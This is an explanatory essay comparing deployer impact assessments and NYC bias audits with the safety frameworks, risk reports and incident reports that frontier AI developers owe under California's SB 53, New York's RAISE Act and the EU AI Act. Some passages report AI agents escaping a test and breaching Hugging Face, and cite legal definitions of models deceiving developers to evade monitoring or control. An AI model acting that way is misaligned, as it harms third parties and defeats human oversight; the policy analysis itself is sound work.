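# What Deployer Impact Assessments Teach About Documentation Duties for Frontier AI Developers

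## Impact assessments, frontier developers and how to compare them

A documentation duty is a legal requirement that an organisation set down in writing what harm its technology may do and how it guards against that harm. Legislators have imposed such duties on organisations that use automated tools to make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, who gets a loan, or who qualifies for a benefit or a visa. They have also imposed them on developers that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Duties on the users of automated tools go back to the late 2010s, and for some of these there is a record of what organisations wrote and what happened as a result. Duties on the developers of the most capable models are mostly months old. Predictions about how the newer documents will work therefore have to rely partly on experience with the older ones, and they are reliable only to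 the extent that the two settings are similar.

### An employer and a model developer

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system to make or inform decisions about people. For example, an employer in New York City that receives two thousand job applications a year is a deployer if it buys a tool to score them and its recruiters open only the files above a certain score. The vendor that built the tool is not a deployer unless it also uses the tool for its own hiring.

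An impact assessment is a deployer's written account of a system's purpose, its likely harms and the safeguards around it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as passed, would have required a Colorado employer with the same tool to state the tool's purpose and the setting in which it operated. The employer would also have had to analyse whether the tool carried a foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination and record what it had done to reduce that risk. The assessment would have had to describe the tool's input data and output scores, the metrics used to judge its performance, what the employer told applicants, and how it monitored the tool after deployment. The employer would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification.

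*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) uses the term more loosely, for any structured process that helps people understand the implications of a proposed AI system. By that definition, a company that builds a system can also write an impact assessment, and Microsoft has required them for its own AI products. The older laws mostly place the duty to write one on the organisation that uses the system.

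New York City requires a narrower assessment, called a bias audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes it as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two (or how it scores them). The auditor must also calculate each group's impact ratio, which is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary and renew the audit every year. Local Law 144, the city ordinance that requires the audit, does not require the employer to act on a low ratio, though anti-discrimination law may.

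A bias audit is not strictly an impact assessment. An outsider performs it, it covers one kind of harm, and it need not include the employer's reasons for using the tool or the safeguards on its use. It belongs in the comparison because it is a compulsory document about the harm an AI tool may do, and part of it is public.

A company about to release a general-purpose model cannot list in advance all the ways customers will use it, or the people those uses will affect. Customers will use it to write software, answer letters and summarise contracts, and some may use it to screen job applicants. Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, such a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, with additional duties,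 if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The main documents are safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. A risk report covers the risks of a particular model or period; one example is the transparency report that California requires by the time a model is released. In California, severe risk means catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct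 that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models require related documents. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the RAISE Act with the California statute.

A frontier developer can also be a deployer, for example when it uses its own model to screen job applicants. The term "developer" in Colorado's Act covers the vendor of a hiring tool, and selling such a tool is a different business from training a frontier model.

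### The older record

Canada's federal government has the longest public record of such assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before putting an automated decision system into production. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) dates the requirement to April 2019 and lists the employment and transportation agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have completed assessments. The results are published online, so researchers can study what departments wrote.

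New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. Employers must post their audit summaries or link to them, so outsiders can look for the postings, and researchers have measured how many employers comply.

Europe has more experience with impact assessments, but it is harder to observe. Article 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It names automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects as one such case. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. Organisations have had to do this since 2018. Article 35 does not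 require them to publish the assessments, so outsiders learn about them from regulators and from organisations that choose to publish theirs.

California's privacy risk assessment rules are too new for the regulator to have a record of assessments. Wilson (2025), in *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for When and How a Business Must Conduct Risk Assessments*, reports that the board of the state's privacy agency approved the rules in July 2025. The rules cover, among others, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about consumers. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a business must already assess new high-risk processing before it starts, but has until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026. The first submissions are due on 1 April 2028. Those submissions will contain only an attestation and a summary, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk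 Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026).

In May 2026, Colorado legislators replaced the state's 2024 Act with a law that does not require impact assessments. The original "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so no deployer ever had to write an assessment under it. The episode may help explain why a legislature gives up a documentation duty, but it provides no evidence of how deployers fulfil one.

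### When a lesson carries over

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) draws lessons for AI documentation from the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have written since 1970. The paper attributes the statements' shortcomings to agencies weighing effects piecemeal, which turned the statements into justifications for projects, and to engineers and planners being poorly trained for the work. It also credits the requirement that agencies respond formally to every public comment with opening up decisions they had previously made in private. This history relies on a few studies from 1976 to 1991, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as proof.

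According to Mehta and colleagues, public statements opened up the agencies because of the duty to reply. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to include in its transparency report a way for people to contact it, but that provision doesn't require the developer to answer. Without a duty to reply, there is little reason to expect published safety frameworks to open up AI companies in the same way.

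Testing a claimed lesson therefore means identifying what caused the earlier result and checking whether that cause is present for frontier developers. If it is, the lesson carries over with as much support as the original evidence gave it. If the cause is absent or much weaker, the lesson may still be true, but the earlier experience is no reason to believe it. Each test should check four differences between the settings, any of which can remove a cause: the number of regulated firms, who writes the standard, the resources of firms and regulators, and whether the harm is frequent enough to count.

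Local Law 144 applies to every employer and employment agency that uses a covered tool to fill a job in New York City, potentially thousands of firms. Canada's assessment requirement covers a smaller group. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems across 42 departments and agencies in the federal AI Register of November 2025, not all of which need an assessment. SB 53's thresholds cover so few companies that a regulator could know each by name. A failure that happened because firms could go unnoticed among many others is therefore a poor guide to frontier developers. However, a regulator that receives only a few frameworks has little to compare each one with.

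Who writes the standard differs even more. Canadian departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* fixes the weight of each. A project that scores 90 of the 169 possible risk points, or 53 per cent, falls in Level III, "high impact". If the department also earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 per cent, to 76.5 points or 45 per cent, and the project drops to Level II. A department can slant its answers, but it can't change the thresholds between levels. Colorado's deployers would have measured their tools against discrimination law, which they did not write either. The GDPR leaves organisations more room to judge what is proportionate.

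A large frontier developer defines its own thresholds for dangerous capability, describes its own mitigations, and then has to comply with what it wrote. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Lessons about how organisations behave under a fixed questionnaire should therefore be applied with care, because a developer can revise a standard it finds awkward, which a Canadian department cannot do.

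The comparison should account for the resources of both the firm and the regulator. Colorado's legislators expected some deployers to know little about the tools they bought, so they limited the assessment to what the deployer reasonably knew or could obtain and required vendors to supply the necessary documentation. A frontier developer built the model itself, and a large one has more than $500 million in revenue. Lack of money or access to the system is therefore a much weaker explanation for a thin assessment from a frontier developer than for one from a deployer. The developer's regulator, however, may be as short of specialists as the regulators of deployers were, or shorter.

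Catastrophes are too rare for a clean yearly record to show that a frontier developer's safeguards work. Bias audits give the public a yearly figure on how a hiring tool treats different groups, but this is a poor reason to ask frontier developers for an audited yearly record of the catastrophes their models have caused. The bias audit's figure is meaningful because the tool scores a great many people. In the example above, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the pass rates differ by ten percentage points. The standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about two points, so the gap is nearly five times as large, and one year of data is enough to rule out luck.

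Bias audits are useful because they have plenty of outcomes to count. Catastrophes, as SB 53 defines them, are too rare for that lesson to carry over. One developer's models might cause a catastrophe once in twenty years on average, and another's once in a thousand years. If catastrophes occur independently and at a steady rate, the first developer has a 78 per cent chance of causing none in five years, and the second has a 99.5 per cent chance. Both would most likely report zero catastrophes every year, although the first is fifty times as dangerous. Developers can test thousands of times whether a model helps with a dangerous task, but the results measure only what the model does in the test. Inferring the risk of real catastrophes from them requires a further argument that a bias audit doesn't need.

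Johnson and Heidari's classroom experiment is a sounder analogy. In March 2023 they divided 38 students into teams of three or four and assigned them the roles of machine-learning scientist, product manager and user representative. In an 80-minute class, each team filled in one of three real impact assessment templates, from Canada's Treasury Board, the US federal CIO Council or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that interviews job candidates. The others assessed a chatbot with the same capabilities whose users decide what it is for, which put them close to a frontier developer's position. Before and after the exercise, the students wrote down the issues they thought most important.

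The harms that students added afterwards reflected the template they had used. Only five students newly listed stereotyping, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which prompts for it. Several who had used the CIO Council's template, the only one with a question about children, worried about how a general-purpose chatbot would affect children. This is probably because people who assess a system using a list focus on the items it includes.

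That cause is present for frontier developers. SB 53 gives them a list of three routes to disaster in a single incident. A risk team working through the list is not prompted to consider harm that accumulates through many small incidents, or a disaster that happens by a fourth route. The number of firms and the rarity of the harm don't matter, because the effect occurs while people are writing. Developers' resources probably weaken the effect, since specialists who have studied these risks for years depend less on prompts than students with only an hour. Designing their own frameworks may strengthen it, since developers then supply some of the prompts themselves and can omit any they would rather not answer. The size of the effect among professional risk teams is unknown. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, relied on what students reported about their own thinking, and call their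 evidence preliminary.

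## What frontier developers must write, publish and file

Three bodies of law supply the lists that a frontier developer's risk team works through: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. One model can fall under all three. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue starts training a general-purpose model in February 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. That is three times the threshold in California and New York, and thirty times the EU's. The company's engineers begin using the model for their own work in June, and in September the company releases it to customers in both states and in the EU. It owes these documents:

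| Due | Document | Recipient | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duty, with a review at least once a year | Safety framework | The public, on the company's website | SB 53, § 22757.12(a)–(b); RAISE Act |
| Every two years, and when ownership changes | Disclosure statement | New York's new oversight office | RAISE Act |
| Within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | Notification | European Commission | AI Act, Article 52 |
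| Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before release | Safety and Security Framework | EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 55, through the Code of Practice |
| Every three months (California also accepts another reasonable schedule) | Internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's office | SB 53, § 22757.12(d); RAISE Act |
| By release | Transparency report | The public | SB 53, § 22757.12(c); RAISE Act |
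| By release | Model Report | EU AI Office | AI Act, Article 55, through the Code of Practice |
| By release | Technical documentation | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) |
| By release | Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) |
| By release | Summary of training content | The public | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) |
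| After a serious incident: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 2 to 15 days in the EU | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's office; EU AI Office | SB 53, § 22757.13; RAISE Act; AI Act, Article 55, through the Code of Practice |

No regulator has to approve any of these documents before the company releases the model.

### California: SB 53

Most of the Californian documents depend on the safety framework. The California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

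1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
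6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model differs enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that staff follow these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

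SB 53 lets each company choose its approach. When setting thresholds, for example, one company might write that a model counts as dangerous if novices using it complete twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices using a search engine. Another might require five times as many, and a third might rely on the judgement of a panel of biologists. All three would satisfy the duty to describe an approach.

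Every frontier developer, including one with revenue below $500 million, must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a system card, the technical report that developers often publish alongside a model.

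Giving outside testers access to a model does not count as releasing it if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. In the example, the company could give testers access in July and owe no transparency report until September. The report covers only assessments that the company carried out under its own framework. If the framework provides for two tests, a report that summarises those two is complete.

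The company's engineers will have used the model for three months by then. SB 53's internal-use summary covers this kind of use. The company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Office keeps it confidential. This is one of the few provisions in SB 53 that produces information about a model before the public can use it, but it does not itself require the company to make an assessment. That obligation has to come from what the company wrote in its framework about managing the risks of internal use.

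Incident reports are the only Californian documents that an event triggers. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

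The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting incidents, as CalMatters pointed out in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On a plain reading, a cyberattack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is reportable only if the model also deceived its own developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the breach, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported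 in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which according to CalMatters would include the recent attacks.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026) says the Act's framework provision uses the same language as California's SB 53. The amended Act also borrows that law's transparency report, its thresholds for computing power and revenue, and most of its definition of catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must send summaries of internal-use assessments every three months to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

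A company that has written the documents California requires should therefore have little new to write for New York. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois adopted its law that July and went further than the other two states by requiring annual outside audits.

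New York's main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The reporting period can therefore also start earlier than in California. Suppose the company's security team finds strong evidence of a critical safety incident on a Monday morning and confirms it on Friday. The New York report is due on Thursday morning, before the confirmation. If "discovering" an incident in California means confirming it, the Californian report is not due until 15 days after that Friday. SB 53 does not define the word, so a Californian regulator could argue that discovery happened on Monday.

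An early report will often be incomplete or wrong. New York and California both let developers file an amended report when they learn more. The shorter deadline probably gives the office earlier warning but less reliable first reports.

The disclosure statement has no counterpart in SB 53. A large frontier developer must identify itself and list the names it does business under, its principal address and its New York offices. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns, or has owned in the past five years, 5 per cent or more of it. The statements give the state a register of the companies it supervises, but no information about their models.

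The new office's power to make rules could matter more in the long run. Wiley Rein reports that the office may impose additional reporting or publication requirements, including for post-incident information. If developers' first reports are vague, the office could demand more detail without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's own.

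### The EU: Articles 53 and 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. The provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, where the data came from and how much computing power and energy the training used. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers.

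The second of these duties resembles Colorado's original plan to make vendors give deployers documentation. An employer that uses a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model depends on information passing from the model's developer to the tool's vendor, and then to the employer. Article 53 covers the first step.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could have a significant effect across the EU, for example on public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model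 and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate is the most important difference from California. Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, whatever its own documents promise. Under SB 53, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk and does nothing about it breaches its framework only if the framework promised action.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these short articles into detailed commitments. It is voluntary, but providers that follow it can use it to show compliance with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A signatory to the safety and security chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework. The framework describes the signatory's risk tiers and the mitigations each tier requires, when during development it will run further evaluations, who in the company is responsible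 for systemic risk, and when it expects its models to reach higher tiers. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of finalising it.

The Model Report applies the framework to one model. It describes the model's capabilities and behaviour, documents the risk assessment and mitigations, and justifies the decision to proceed. The justification must include the conditions under which it would no longer hold. For instance, if a company considers a model safe because it refuses requests for help with pathogens, discovering a reliable way round the refusals would undermine that argument. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include such conditions.

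Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks the model might pose. If lists influence which risks teams notice, as Johnson and Heidari's classroom experiment suggests, this requirement may partly counteract the effect, though the experiment did not test that.

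The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code therefore covers a serious cyberattack that injures nobody, which SB 53 does not.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing doesn't change which articles of the Act apply. Meta must still satisfy Articles 53 and 55 for any model within their scope, but it has to show compliance by other means. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

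### Compared with an impact assessment

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment serves here as the typical deployer assessment.

| Document | Author | Subject | Standard applied | Moment of writing | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's impact assessment (Canada) | Department that will use the system | One system and the decisions it informs | Government questionnaire with fixed scores | Before the system goes into production | The public |
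| Safety framework | Large frontier developer | The company's handling of severe risk across its models | The company's own thresholds; in the EU, also the duty to mitigate | Before release, with regular reviews | The public in the two states; the AI Office in the EU |
| Risk report at release | Frontier developer | One model | The company's own framework | By release | The public in the two states; the AI Office in the EU |
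| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | The company's own use of its models | The company's own framework | Usually every three months | One state office in each state |

The new documents from frontier developers differ from deployers' impact assessments most in their subject. A Canadian department can describe the people its system will affect, such as visa applicants, and what happens to them if the system is wrong. A frontier developer's documents describe what a model can do and how the company limits it, so they cannot replace an impact assessment by the employer or agency that later uses the model.

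When a document is written matters for a different reason. An impact assessment can come before nearly all of the harm it covers, because a benefits system harms few applicants before it is in use. A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face. The relevant documents for that period are the framework and the internal-use summary, and even a good transparency report in September would not help.

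### Why legislators chose documents over technical rules

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. CalMatters reports that it would have subjected the largest developers to outside safety audits, required a mechanism for shutting models down and clarified developers' liability for harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that critics had feared the bill would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes another complaint, that the bill's threshold for computing power would soon be outdated, covering routine models and missing smaller ones with dangerous capabilities. Partly in response, later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

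After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for an alternative. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach they called "trust but verify", and the legislature cited the group's principles in SB 53. They point out that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and disclose little of it. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 31 per cent for transparency about risk mitigations and 15 per cent for transparency about a model's downstream impact. The science of evaluating models is also immature, so a legislature that wrote a technical test into law would have little basis for choosing one. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the developers' expertise while making sure outsiders can check their claims.

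Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as their main historical example. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but publicly stressed uncertainty, and in 1966 the government required only a one-line warning on packets. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies with private knowledge of a risk can delay regulation if nobody makes them disclose it. They do not claim that AI companies have the same motives.

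Frontier AI developers also have private knowledge, and outsiders may depend on it more than they did with tobacco. Researchers could link smoking to lung cancer by counting deaths, without seeing any company documents, but nobody can estimate the risk of a rare AI catastrophe that way. This strengthens the case for compulsory disclosure, but it also makes the disclosures harder to check. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe transparency alone as insufficient and call for independent verification.

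Bommasani and colleagues also cite building codes, and they credit the success of these technical rules to long trial and error. California, for example, limits the height of a household stair to 7.5 inches, and builders still put up houses every day. Frontier AI has had much less trial and error, which is also a poor way to learn about catastrophes. The comparison supports starting with documentation requirements, but also suggests that legislators should adopt technical rules once they know enough to write them.

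Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules and giving government bodies some power to verify what companies claim. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and expect California to strengthen the system. Singer was a lead writer of both this report and the earlier one, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the earlier report, also worked on this one. *Trust but Verify* therefore develops the same argument more than it independently supports it.

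The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports mandated transparency. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, though a starting point may need additions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

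### Disclosure without a minimum standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that disclosure sets no minimum standard for safety. The advocacy group argues that a company could comply with SB 53 by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law would also not require a company to reduce a serious risk it discovered in a model already on the market.

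The group is largely right about the statute. A court might refuse to accept a page that contained no protocols, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But that would exclude only an extreme case, and a framework with real but weak protocols would still qualify. The legislature acknowledged the limit in its findings, where it said that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

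New York came closer to setting a minimum safety standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Wiley Rein's summary of the amended Act lists no such prohibition.

The suit over the Hugging Face breach shows how the lack of a minimum standard for securing tests can complicate a state's case. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its testing environments. Rubio-Licht reports that the two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, which a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology said rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". With a minimum standard, the state could have argued more simply that OpenAI had failed to meet it.

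*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Newsom wants the legislature to pass a bill within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

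This episode is weak evidence that the documents themselves lead to better rules. The sequence appears to match what Ziosi and colleagues hoped for, with disclosure first and firmer rules later. But CalMatters attributes Newsom's change of course to public alarm about AI, including the attacks by agents that had escaped from tests, which were in the news. The confidential summaries may also have influenced officials, but outsiders can't tell.

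As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for eleven full months, so a developer on the default schedule could have filed three or four internal-use summaries. The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's duties have applied to new models for sixteen months, but the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to begin publishing annual, anonymised summaries of the incident reports it has reviewed.

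## Which companies are covered, and who decides

A company doesn't write these documents until it accepts that the law applies to it, or until someone else can show that it does. New York City's hiring law leaves that judgement almost entirely to employers. California's SB 53 bases coverage mainly on the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue. The largest AI companies are clearly covered, but a developer near either threshold still has some room to decide for itself whether it is.

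### How an employer classifies its own tool

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making" in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

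Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool, so the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. The law applies. If the employer cuts the score to 33 per cent and raises the interview to 34, most of the same applicants would probably still get jobs, but the tool falls outside the law as long as the score never overrules the other two.

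The employer makes this judgement privately and doesn't have to file it. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, the city keeps no central collection of audits and offers no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion. An employer that posts nothing may have decided its tool is exempt, may have no tool, or may be breaking the law.

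### What 155 students found

The researchers trained 155 Cornell students to look for the required documents as a job applicant would. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers and employers from a pilot search. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, looking for a bias audit and the notice telling applicants about the tool. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

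| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5.2%) | 12 (4.5%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3.2%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (4.6%) | 13 (3.3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The pilot search was for posted audits, so including employers from it probably raised the share. The count of notices may be too low because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

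The researchers refuse to read these figures as a compliance rate of about 5 per cent, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law obliged to post an audit. If 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 audits would mean that about 90 per cent complied, but if 300 did, the rate would be 6 per cent. The number of audits that should count is also uncertain, since one employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

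The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach. They list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence, which have different legal consequences:

| Why the search found nothing | Legal position |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | Exempt |
| It uses a tool and doesn't know about the law | In breach if the tool is covered |
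| It uses a tool and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Exempt if it is right, in breach if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still waiting for an auditor | In breach if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and has decided not to post it | In breach if it uses the tool |
| It has an audit and sends applicants the notice by email or post | Compliant on the notice |
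| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly compliant |

Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer could say this because it had no tool or because it had interpreted the law as not covering its tool, and the researchers had no power to check which was true.

An employer with a poor audit has a strong reason not to post it. Federal regulators and courts often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so posting one could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not posting at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a federal discrimination suit can cost much more. The city also relied on complaints to find violations, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published. New York's State Comptroller has since audited the city's enforcement.

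The published audits are consistent with this incentive. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, since an employer may remove an audit because it has stopped using the tool. But the posted audits are a poor guide to how hiring tools in the city perform.

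Letting employers leave the law's scope may do some good. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. If the law makes employers rely less on tools they don't understand, it changes their conduct even when they produce no document. But nobody can measure how often this happens.

### Two numbers in place of a judgement

The researchers' main recommendation was to define coverage by a tool's purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would count, no matter how much weight the employer gave it. SB 53's thresholds have the same advantage, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of how its developer uses it.

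The thresholds also pick out well-known companies. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a federal draft with the same $500 million line would cover. Anyone can check whether these five have published a safety framework, and a missing one would be good grounds to suspect a breach. The Cornell researchers had no such grounds for suspecting any of the 373 employers without a posted audit.

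In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee narrowed the definition of a large developer by adding an annual revenue threshold of $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. A developer with $200 million in revenue would have had to produce the full set of documents under the July version, but has to produce only a basic transparency report under the final law.

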